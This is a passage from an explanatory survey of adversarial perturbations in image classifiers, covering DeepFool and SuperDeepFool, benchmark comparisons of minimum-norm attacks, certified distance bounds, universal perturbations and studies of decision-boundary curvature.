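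| Round | Point reached by DeepFool | Distance from (2, 2) | Cosine | Distance after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.569, 0.620) | 1.446 | 0.966 | 1.396 |
| 2 | (1.240, 0.785) | 1.433 | 0.983 | 1.410 |
| 3 | (1.475, 0.675) | 1.425 | 0.993 | 1.414 |
| True minimum | (1.386, 0.721) | 1.419 | 1 | 1.419 |

The points alternate between the two sides of the true minimum, getting closer to it. DeepFool's original perturbation was only 1.9% longer than the smallest one because this boundary bends gently and has just two dimensions.

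In this example, the projected distances are lower bounds. An ellipse is convex, so it lies on the far side of each of its tangent lines, and the distance to a tangent can't exceed the distance to the ellipse. After three rounds, the true distance must be between 1.414 and 1.425. A deep network's decision regions may not be convex, so the projected distance isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound there. If the boundary bends the other way, the projected point may already have a new label, in which case the algorithm stops after one round.

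On a small CIFAR-10 network, the size of the perturbation depended on how DeepFool steps and projections were alternated. DeepFool alone gave a median perturbation of 0.15. One DeepFool step followed by three projections reduced it only to 0.14, while three steps followed by one projection gave 0.11. Running DeepFool until the label changed before each projection gave 0.10, and this became the standard version. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that repeated projections undo the progress towards the boundary.

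The SuperDeepFool paper proves that repeated projection either makes the perturbation perpendicular to the decision boundary or shrinks it to zero, but it has no proof for alternating projection with DeepFool's steps, as SuperDeepFool does. In practice, SuperDeepFool's perturbations are still far from perpendicular. The average cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal rose to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10, which correspond to 44 and 37 degrees.

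### Comparison with other minimum-norm attacks

Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, instead of the most damaging one within a fixed limit, go by the name of minimum-norm attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool with DeepFool and five others:

- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, works like the penalised optimiser of 2013, but with a penalty that falls to zero once the label changes.
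- DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) follows the gradient on a sphere around the input, and shrinks the sphere after a success or enlarges it after a failure.
- FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) extends DDN to other norms.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) linearises the boundary as DeepFool does, but uses more elaborate projections to stay close to both the boundary and the original input.
- ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial Attack) adjusts the penalty weight while it runs, which saves the repeated searches of C&W.

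The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | MNIST, robust network | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 5.31 (43) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| C&W | 0.12 (90,000) | mostly failed (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
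| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 1.46 (1,000) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 1.34 (1,000) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 3.34 (10,000) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 1.37 (52) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

DeepFool's median perturbation was 2.9 times the size of the best method's on the CIFAR-10 network and 4.2 times on the robust MNIST network. It also failed to change the label of 6.6% of the MNIST images. SuperDeepFool found the smallest perturbations on three of the four networks, with less than twice DeepFool's computation. ALMA found slightly smaller perturbations on MNIST, but it needed about 20 times as many gradients, and its median rose fourfold when limited to 100 iterations.

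The threefold gap on CIFAR-10 may be an overestimate. In an appendix, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a median perturbation size of 0.19 for DeepFool on a network of the same design. A line search reduces this to 0.16, a little under twice the 0.09 that SuperDeepFool reaches with a line search. On three adversarially trained networks, the line search shortened DeepFool's median perturbation by 15 to 19%. It only requires running the network forwards at a few more points, so it is worth adding when DeepFool is used to measure distance.

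The excess varies between networks, which matters more than a constant excess would because it can change their ranking. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. Max-pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool. DeepFool got the direction right but overstated the gain, showing more than a doubling instead of an increase of about a third.

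SuperDeepFool's perturbations were also useful for training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it on these perturbations. Its median distance to the decision boundary, measured with SuperDeepFool, was 1.01, compared with 0.73 for an existing network trained on DDN's perturbations. Its decision function was also less curved. The other four attacks in the comparison needed perturbations at least as large, on average, for the fine-tuned network as for the DDN-trained one. Yet its accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 was 68.1%, only 0.6 percentage points higher. A larger median distance need not raise accuracy much at a particular limit, because the gain there depends mainly on images whose distance is close to that limit.

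### AttackBench

The comparisons above come from SuperDeepFool's developers, and new attacks usually win the comparisons in the papers that introduce them. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tried to compare attacks fairly. It ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of these on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and kept its default settings apart from a few changes needed to stay within that limit.

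Their optimality score compares an attack with the best result from the whole pool. For each image, they take the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. They then draw two curves of accuracy against ε, one for the pool's best results and one for the attack under test. Let ε₀ be the limit at which the pool's best results reduce accuracy to zero, and ρ the accuracy without any attack. The score is

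(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve)

with both areas running from 0 to ε₀. An attack that always matches the pool's best gets 1, or 100%.

Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, with best known distances of 1 and 3. Then ε₀ is 3, and the area under the best curve is the average distance, 2. If an attack finds perturbations of 2 and 3, the area under its curve is 2.5, so its score is (3 − 2.5) / (3 − 2), or 50%. Its average perturbation is only 25% longer than the best known average, so a low score doesn't directly measure the excess length.

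On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, DDN and APGD (a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size) both scored 92.9%. DeepFool scored 40.6% in the Foolbox library and 32.3% in the ART library, and both versions appear in Cinà and colleagues' table of the worst performers. The single-step fast gradient method scored close to DeepFool, at 37.9%, and beat it in the ℓ∞ norm by 62.9% to 46.8%. Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful ε separately for each image, which removed a disadvantage the fast gradient method had in the 2016 comparison, so its higher score does not necessarily reverse the 2016 results.

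DeepFool scores low partly because it stops when the label changes, while DDN keeps looking for a smaller perturbation. On an ordinary WRN-28-10 network, Foolbox's DeepFool made about 160 passes per image and scored 67.2%, while DDN used the full 2,000 and scored 98%. DDN took about 12 times as long, so DeepFool is still useful when speed matters more than precision.

Default settings and coding errors also matter. On the same network, ART's DeepFool exhausted its budget, changed the label of only 78.1% of the images and scored 47.9%. The DeepFool implementation in TorchAttacks, another library, can crash when it processes images in batches. Default settings affected APGD even more. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, its original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default, so it runs out of passes before it can try smaller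 perturbations. On ImageNet, two versions of APGD with different default loss functions scored 95.9% and 36.2% in the ℓ2 norm. A report of a distance found with DeepFool or APGD therefore omits something important if it doesn't name the implementation.

SuperDeepFool isn't among the 20 attacks that Cinà and colleagues ranked. In the conference version, *AttackBench* (2025), they announced a leaderboard that would keep adding new attacks. The seven minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues combined in 2026 include DDN, FMN and ALMA but neither DeepFool nor SuperDeepFool. Like DeepFool, their new version of APGD uses a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, in this case to set its initial search radius.

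Scionis and colleagues also found that no single attack was best everywhere, so they built ensembles of attacks and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. They used 17 defended networks to choose the attacks and tested the ensembles on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, the ℓ2 ensemble scored at least 98.4% on each of the 13 and matched or beat AutoAttack on 12.

### When the gradient misleads

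Some defences change the gradient more than they move the decision boundary. RobustBench warns that certain kinds of defence often make gradient-based attacks harder without substantially improving robustness. This is called gradient masking, and DeepFool is especially vulnerable to it.

One of the CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench has a defence of this kind. Foolbox's DeepFool changed the label of every image after about 100 passes, but it scored 0.9%, which means that nearly all of its perturbations were at least as large as the largest one the best attacks needed for any image. The success rate gives no sign of this problem, and a researcher who looked only at the distances would have thought the network extremely robust. FAB, which also relies on linearising the boundary, scored 1.2% in its better-maintained version, while APGD scored 95.8% and DDN 83.2%.

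The likely reason is that a misleadingly small gradient makes DeepFool's step far too long, so it may carry the image across several regions at once. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the step size. These attacks can still step in a wrong direction, but they control the size of each step and can correct the error later. That one network also lowers the average score of Foolbox's DeepFool from about 50% to 40.6%.

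SuperDeepFool has the same weakness, as its developers acknowledge. Researchers usually counter gradient masking with an adaptive attack, which is redesigned for the particular defence. Yue and colleagues used a gradient-friendly copy of their retinal filter for this purpose. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that geometric methods such as SuperDeepFool have no standard way to be adapted, whereas most research has focused on attacks that follow a loss.

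### Bounding the error near the boundary

Attack comparisons show that DeepFool's answer is too large, but they can't say how far any answer is from the true distance. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error*, prove a bound for a simpler method. It computes the gradient once, at the original input x, and follows it in a straight line until the label changes. Let t be the length of that line and d the true boundary distance. Since the line ends on the boundary, d is at most t. For a chosen ρ between √2 and 2, they prove that

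t/ρ < d ≤ t

for every input within a certain radius σ of the boundary. Close to the boundary, the gradient at x points almost straight at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary around that point is almost flat. The line must then hit it before going much too far.

The proof assumes that the score gap f is smooth, meaning that one can differentiate it any number of times. It also assumes that f is positive outside some large ball, which keeps the boundary finite in extent, and that the gradient of f is nonzero everywhere on the boundary. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, aren't smooth. Brau and colleagues argue that one can treat such a network as a close approximation of a smooth function. This is reasonable in practice, but the proof still doesn't cover the actual network.

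They also derive a lower bound on the radius σ. The bound is largest at ρ ≈ 1.461, where σ is at least 0.135 times the ratio of the gradient's smallest length near the boundary to the fastest rate at which the gradient changes there. The radius is infinite for a straight boundary, because the gradient never changes, and small for a strongly curved one.

For the ellipse, the straight line from (2, 2) has a length of 1.474. Dividing by 1.461 gives 1.009. The true distance of 1.419 lies between these two numbers, so the inequality holds. But the gradient's length falls to 4 on the ellipse, and the gradient changes at a rate of up to 8, so the formula guarantees the inequality only within a radius of at most 0.067. The starting point is more than 20 times that far from the ellipse.

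For a real network, computing σ would require knowing every point where the gradient vanishes. Brau and colleagues instead estimated it from 60% of the test images on four small networks. At ρ = 1.461, the estimates were 0.59 for MNIST, 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.58 for German traffic signs. They then ran four attacks with perturbations no larger than t/ρ. For images within the estimated radius, no attack succeeded on MNIST or the traffic signs, but a few did on the other two. The lower bound is therefore a good estimate for images near the boundary, but it doesn't guarantee that smaller perturbations will fail.

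DeepFool did better in these experiments than in the SuperDeepFool comparison. Its average distance was 22 to 30% above the best distance that DeepFool, DDN or a slow penalty method found for each image. It probably benefited because the networks were smaller than most of those in the SuperDeepFool comparison and the averages left out images far from the boundary, where a linear approximation is more likely to be inaccurate. DeepFool found smaller perturbations than the straight-line method on three of the four networks, but Brau and colleagues knew of no bound on its error at a given input.

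### Exact distances and certificates

For a ReLU network, the distance to the nearest adversarial example can in principle be computed exactly. Each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is affine. Mixed-integer programming searches over these states and the perturbation together, and can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one. For two small MNIST networks, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports either an adversarial example or a certificate that none exists for every test image, at every perturbation limit tested.

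*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. ReLU networks can represent any logical formula, so a method that quickly found adversarial examples for every network could also quickly solve the standard hard problems of logic. This is a worst-case result, and the problem may be much easier for particular networks.

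Marro and Lombardi also used exact distances to check how close attacks come to the smallest perturbation. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the best result from a pool of seven attacks was on average 2.04 to 4.65% larger than the true minimum. They could also predict the exact distance from the pool's best result, with an average R² above 0.99. This supports AttackBench's use of the pool's best result as a substitute for the true minimum, at least for networks small enough to check. On a large network, all the attacks might miss the same nearby boundary point, and the optimality score would not show it.

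Certificates for bigger networks usually give a lower bound that is less than the true distance. The methods calculate a range that each unit's output must stay within, rather than following every combination of states, and check whether the label could change. If the ranges are too wide, the method can't certify an input even when no adversarial example exists. In their review of the field as of 2022, Brau and colleagues judged complete verification infeasible for networks of ordinary size. They considered β-CROWN, which splits the problem according to the states of the ReLU units, among the more scalable methods. However, they judged it better suited to the ℓ∞ norm than to the ℓ2 norm that DeepFool normally uses.

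CLEVER, a method from the same period, estimates a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation by sampling gradients around the input, but the estimate can be too high. When Brau and colleagues limited CLEVER to 20 gradient evaluations per class, its estimate exceeded the best known distance for 32 to 67% of images near the boundary. Their own bound did so for at most 0.54%. The limit put CLEVER at a disadvantage, since its recommended setting uses about 500,000 evaluations.

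Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and combines the predictions. One can then prove, without analyzing the network's internal structure, that no perturbation below a certain size changes the new classifier's label. The proof doesn't apply to the original network, whose boundary may still pass very close to the input.

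## What perturbations show about the shape of the boundary

Adding a minimal perturbation r to an input x gives one point on the decision boundary, x + r. Because r is perpendicular to the boundary there, it also gives the boundary's direction, so near x + r the boundary closely follows the flat surface perpendicular to r. DeepFool only approximates the point and the direction, since its perturbations are often too long and far from perpendicular. Even an exact r isn't enough to determine how far away the boundary is in other directions or how much it bends. That takes many perturbations, and researchers have chosen them in quite different ways.

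### Random noise

Images can keep their label under heavy random noise even when a tiny perturbation in the right direction would change it. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how large this difference in robustness should be.

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance Δ from x, and let n be the direction that leads straight to it, with length 1. Moving a distance t in some other direction v, also of length 1, brings the image closer to the boundary by t(v·n). It arrives when t = Δ/(v·n). If v is random and the input has d dimensions, the squares of v's components add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The part of v along n therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and

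t ≈ √d × Δ

This is only a typical value. Even if one can move both forwards and backwards along v, the perturbation must exceed about 1.5√d × Δ for half of all random directions, because some run nearly parallel to the boundary.

The same reasoning covers a mixture of chance and design, in which an attacker gets a random subspace of m dimensions and looks for the smallest label-changing perturbation inside it. On average, the subspace contains a share m/d of the squared length of n, which gives

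size ≈ √(d/m) × Δ

With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is the minimal perturbation. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has d = 150,528, so √d is about 388. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the boundary is 50 away from the picture. The average ImageNet picture has a length of about 50,000 on this scale.

| Dimensions available (m) | Multiple of Δ | Size of perturbation | Share of image's length |
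|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 19,400 | 39% |
| 10 | 123 | 6,100 | 12% |
| 1,505 (1% of d) | 10 | 500 | 1% |
| 150,528 (all) | 1 | 50 | 0.1% |

Random noise has to be plainly visible before it changes the label, but an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions can change it with a perturbation only ten times the size of the minimal one.

A real boundary bends, so the formula holds only if it bends very little. To measure bending, Fawzi and colleagues fit balls against the boundary from both sides, each as large as possible without crossing it. Their curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary. At a distance t from the point of contact, the boundary can have moved away from its tangent plane by about κt²/2. If t is √(d/m) × Δ, that comes to κΔ²d/2m, which is small compared with Δ only when κΔ is small compared with m/d. The condition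 in their theorem has this form:

κΔ ≤ 0.2m / ζd

where ζ is a constant that allows for the random choice of subspace and is close to 1 when m is large. When every nearby class boundary meets the condition, the perturbation is very likely to be between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) × Δ, apart from the random spread that a flat boundary would also produce.

For a single random direction on ImageNet, the condition requires the smallest ball to have a radius at least 750,000 times the boundary distance. Fawzi and colleagues considered κ too hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary instead. The boundary looked nearly straight in these slices except at junctions, where the boundaries with two different classes meet.

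They also tested the formula directly on two small networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and on two ImageNet networks. Using 1,000 images per network and subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the input's dimensions, they found average perturbations 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size. The match is close, but a hundredth of the dimensions is still about 1,500 for ImageNet, so the test doesn't cover a single random direction. The test also used a DeepFool-like method to find both the restricted and the unrestricted perturbations, so an overestimate common to both would cancel out.

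*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise and correlated Gaussian noise. Its bounds also depend on the distance to the boundary, and they accurately predicted the robustness of deep image classifiers.

### One perturbation for many images

Random noise ignores the boundary, while a minimal perturbation fits the boundary near one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for something in between: a single perturbation v that changes the labels of most images. Their algorithm builds v out of DeepFool perturbations:

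1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Take an image x. If x + v already has a different label from x, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + v to find the smallest extra perturbation that changes the label, and add it to v.
4. If v is now larger than the permitted size, replace it with the closest perturbation that isn't.
5. Keep going through the images until v changes the labels of the desired share of them.

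"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute, for each network, a single perturbation v that can be added to any image. It limited v to 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm or 10 in the ℓ∞ norm, each about 4% of the average image's norm. On 50,000 new images, the ℓ2 perturbations changed 82.0 to 90.3% of the labels across six networks, and the ℓ∞ perturbations changed 77.8 to 93.7%. These rates count every changed label, including those that were already wrong.

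The perturbations also carried over between networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks. Processing the training images in a different order produced a different perturbation, almost at right angles to the first, so a network has many of them. On GoogLeNet, most of the altered images ended up in a few dominant classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large parts of the input space.

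Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. After five more epochs of training with a pool of ten, a new universal perturbation changed 76.2% of one network's labels, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the figure was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement.

The boundary must have similar directions near many different images. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of length 2,000 changed 85% of the labels, while a random one of the same length changed 10%. If the boundary's directions near different images were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as the random noise needed to change a label, or roughly 20,000.

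To check this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed minimal perturbations for many images, scaled them to the same length and extracted the directions they had most in common. A few directions accounted for much more of the variation than they would have among random vectors. A random perturbation of length 2,000 built from the top 100 directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of other images. That is well above 10% but well below 85%, so shared boundary directions seem to be only part of the explanation.

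In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) turned this into a theorem. Suppose the boundary is flat near each image and all minimal perturbations lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector of size √(em)/δ times the boundary distance, where e is about 2.718, such that either adding or subtracting it changes the label of all but a share δ of the images. In a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is at most 999, because every perturbation is a combination of differences between the classes' weights. The vector guaranteed to change 80% of the labels is then 260 times the boundary distance. At a boundary distance of 50, its size is 13,000, more than six times what works in practice. The subspace for a deep network is typically larger still, which makes the guarantee weaker.

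Curvature can help explain why one small perturbation works on many images. Suppose an image lies inside a circular boundary of radius R, at a distance Δ from the nearest point. If it moves parallel to the boundary at that point, it reaches the circle after √(2RΔ − Δ²), which is 14.1 for R = 100 and Δ = 1. It would never reach a flat boundary this way. If the boundary bends towards many images in the same direction, one perturbation in that direction can move them all across. For a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary bends towards the images with a curvature of at least κ, the second theorem gives a universal perturbation of size roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, with the boundary distance set to 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that deep networks have such shared directions, and that random vectors drawn from them work well as universal perturbations.

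### Attacks that rely on a nearly flat boundary

Two later methods related to DeepFool simplify their search by treating the boundary as flat. SparseFool, from 2018, tries to change as few pixels as possible. It runs DeepFool to find a boundary point and the boundary's direction there, which give it a flat approximation to the boundary. It then changes the value with the most weight as far as its legal range allows, then the next one, until the image crosses this flat boundary. If the network's label still hasn't changed, SparseFool starts again from the new point. In the toy tumour classifier, whose boundary is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 35, SparseFool leaves x₁ at 10 and lowers x₂ from 10 to 1.25.

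GeoDA, from 2020, works for an attacker who can see only the predicted labels, not the gradients. It finds a boundary point and adds small random perturbations to it. It estimates the perpendicular to the boundary by averaging these perturbations, with each one's sign set by the side of the boundary it lands on. It then searches from the original image in that direction, which leads to the nearest boundary point if the boundary is flat. DeepFool and GeoDA both repeat their steps, so they can succeed even when the boundary curves somewhat, and their success is only weak evidence that it is flat.

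### Connected regions and a few curved directions

A class's decision region could be one large piece or thousands of scattered ones. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* by trying to join pairs of points with the same label without leaving the region. They started with a straight line between the points. If it passed through another region, they moved its midpoint back into the correct region by the smallest possible perturbation, then treated each half the same way.

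They searched for paths between pairs of images that stayed within a single classification region of CaffeNet. In the first 1,000 pairs, both were ordinary images. In another 1,000, one image came from a different class and an adversarial perturbation had moved it into the region. In a third set, that image was random noise perturbed into the region. They found a path every time, and it was usually close to a straight line. The regions aren't convex, though. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually didn't.

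Fawzi and colleagues conclude that deep networks create one connected region per class. Their evidence is good for the pairs they tried, but they checked each path only at sampled points and would have missed a very thin strip of another class. They also tested connectivity on only one network.

Their other experiments measured curvature separately in each direction. At a boundary point z, choose a direction v along the boundary and cut through it with the plane that contains both v and the perpendicular. The cut is a curve, and its curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best at z. If F is a rival class's logit minus the current class's, and H is the matrix of F's second derivatives, then

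κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖)

The curvature is positive if the boundary bends towards the image and negative if it bends away. On the ellipse used to illustrate DeepFool, the nearest point to (2, 2) is (1.386, 0.721). The ellipse curves there about as much as a circle with a radius of 2, and it bends away from (2, 2), so the curvature is −0.49. For a point just inside the ellipse, the same piece of boundary bends towards the point, so the curvature is +0.49.

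In d dimensions, a boundary point has d − 1 principal curvatures. They measure how the boundary bends along perpendicular directions, chosen to make the curvature as large or small as possible. Fawzi and colleagues computed them for two CIFAR-10 networks at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images. Most were close to zero, but a few were clearly positive or negative. The values were biased towards the negative, so on average the boundary bends away from natural images.

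The boundary curved most in similar directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues took the directions of strongest curvature near 100 training images, combined them into a shared set, and found that the boundary also curved strongly in those directions near images they hadn't used. Noise confined to the top 200 shared directions changed many more labels than noise at right angles to them. The researchers also measured the proportion of each perturbation's length that lay within those 200 directions. It was 0.25 for random noise (as expected for 200 of 3,072 dimensions), 0.60 to 0.64 for adversarial perturbations, and only about 0.1 for the difference between two ordinary images. A CIFAR-10 network is therefore most sensitive in directions that contribute little to the differences between images.

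The negative bias can also be used to detect adversarial examples. The average curvature was negative for 97% and 94% of the original images on the two networks, and positive for 96% and 93% of the perturbed ones. The sign changes because a perturbed image has just crossed the boundary, so the curvature is measured from the other side, as with the ellipse. On GoogLeNet, a detector based on this reached more than 95% accuracy. It did worse when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times as long, since the image was then no longer close to the boundary it had crossed. An attacker who knew about the detector could presumably lengthen the perturbations in the same way.

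These findings are consistent with the analysis of random noise. A random direction lies mostly along directions in which the boundary is flat, so it behaves roughly as the √d rule predicts, while a universal perturbation can exploit the few curved ones. Universal perturbations need positive curvature in some shared directions, which is possible even when the average curvature is negative.

### Training for less curvature

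Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. (2018) tested whether reducing curvature makes a network more robust. They had noticed that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved as a function of the input, so they trained networks without adversarial examples but penalised changes in the loss gradient between an image and a nearby point. This method, called curvature regularisation, produced robustness similar to that from adversarial training, which suggests that lower curvature is a cause of robustness and not just a side effect.

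However, the penalty applies to the loss, which can be curved even when the boundary is flat, as in logistic regression. The network fine-tuned on SuperDeepFool's perturbations had a less curved decision function and a larger boundary distance than the DDN-trained network, but this doesn't show that one difference caused the other.

### Up to fifty directions for each image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary itself, in many more directions per image. They first look for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image. Then they look for the smallest one at right angles to the first, then the smallest at right angles to both, and so on. Each search minimises

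1/L(x + δ) + c‖δ‖

where L is the loss for the correct class and c is a constant that they tune during the search. The perturbed image must have a wrong label and legal pixel values, and δ must be perpendicular to all the earlier perturbations. The searches are approximate, so each distance is an upper bound, as with any attack.

Paiton and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and stopped after 50 directions. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 network with an adversarially trained one, and repeated much of the work on a pair of larger networks. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given ℓ2 distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It is calculated from the accuracies they report for the ResNet-50 pair.

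| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, every image had at least ten perpendicular directions in which the boundary was no more than 0.5 away. The distance grew more and more slowly up to the 50th direction, and the perturbations stayed hard to notice throughout. In the adversarially trained network, they became noticeable around the 20th direction.

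A single flat boundary couldn't produce this. If the first perturbation is exactly perpendicular to a flat boundary, every direction at right angles to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine other classes, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine directions. The rest must come from curved boundaries, or from perturbations that aren't exactly perpendicular because the search is imprecise or the pixel limits restrict it.

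The boundary could be close in 50 separate directions and still consist of 50 narrow spikes. To check the space between the directions, Paiton and colleagues made 100 random mixtures of them per subspace and searched for the boundary along each mixture. The distances mostly changed smoothly, although the boundary was occasionally much farther away between two directions than along either. This is evidence against an early suggestion by Szegedy's group that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. The evidence is weakened by the exclusion of any mixture whose boundary point had invalid pixel values. This removed up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one, and the missing distances are probably longer than average.

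The curvature measurements used 50 images, ten directions for each, and networks with smooth units so that second derivatives exist everywhere. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Their average tended to be negative in the ordinary network, as in the 2017 results. Curvature was more extreme within the subspaces of close directions than within random subspaces, and the boundary curved more near adversarial examples than at points between two test images.

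Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter, especially near them. It affected distance and curvature much more than the choice of architecture did. It also tended to increase the variety of wrong classes near an image. Variety rose for eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50 and for six on the larger network, where some of the changes were tiny.

Fifty directions are only 1.6% of CIFAR-10's 3,072. Paiton and colleagues stopped at 50 for lack of computing time, and every image had reached that limit, so the number of directions with a nearby boundary could be far higher. These 50 directions also provide little information about the effect of ordinary noise, because a random perturbation has only about 13% of its length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace, and its effect depends mostly on the other 3,022 dimensions. On MNIST, the search found fewer than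 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, probably because most pixels in a handwritten digit are already at the minimum or maximum allowed value.

### Errors in earlier measurements

Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier measurements are wrong. One problem is that two earlier groups counted or sampled perpendicular directions and then clipped the perturbed images, resetting any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Clipping changes a perturbation's direction, which can make a count of independent directions unreliable. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedures on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular after clipping.

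Paiton and colleagues' other criticism concerns curvature. The usual formula takes the second derivatives H, removes the part along the gradient with a projection matrix P, and divides PHP by the gradient's length. Moosavi Dezfooli's 2019 thesis gives P as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This works only if the gradient is first scaled to length 1, but this condition is missing from the thesis. Paiton and colleagues tested the formula on spheres, whose curvature is one divided by the radius. For a radius of 10 in ten dimensions, the true value is 0.1, and they report an average error of about 150,000. The version in a 2016 paper by Ben Poole and others, which scales the gradient properly, had an error of 0.01.

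The smaller error is harmless. A sphere in ten dimensions has nine principal curvatures, but the formula returns ten values. The extra value is a zero for the gradient's direction, and counting it as a mistake gives an average error of exactly 0.1/10. This error would hardly matter in 3,072 dimensions.

The enormous error probably comes from how Paiton and colleagues computed ∇F∇Fᵀ in their test. This product should be a matrix, but all nine errors they report for the thesis formula match, to within one unit in the last digit, the result of computing it as a single number and subtracting that number from every entry of I. With the correct matrix, the unscaled formula would still give one badly wrong value on a sphere, in the gradient's direction, but the other nine would be right. On less regular surfaces, the missing scaling could distort the other values too. The 2017 paper prints the same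 unscaled P, so its measurements depend on whether its code scaled the gradient. Paiton and colleagues accept that earlier work may have computed the right values in practice.

The main 2017 findings hold either way. Paiton and colleagues, using a separate derivation and different networks, also found curvature of both signs, a negative average near natural images, and stronger curvature in adversarial directions than in random ones. They confirmed that adversarial training reduces the curvature of the boundary itself, which the 2018 work had shown only for the loss. They didn't test whether regions are connected or whether different images share curved directions, so both claims still rest on the original experiments. The √d rule for a single random direction is also still extrapolated from larger subspaces.

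### The size of the boundary

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, use perturbations to estimate the volume of a network's decision boundary, meaning how much boundary there is in a given part of the input space. For a network with two inputs, this volume would be the length of a curve. A boundary with many folds has a larger volume than a smooth one.

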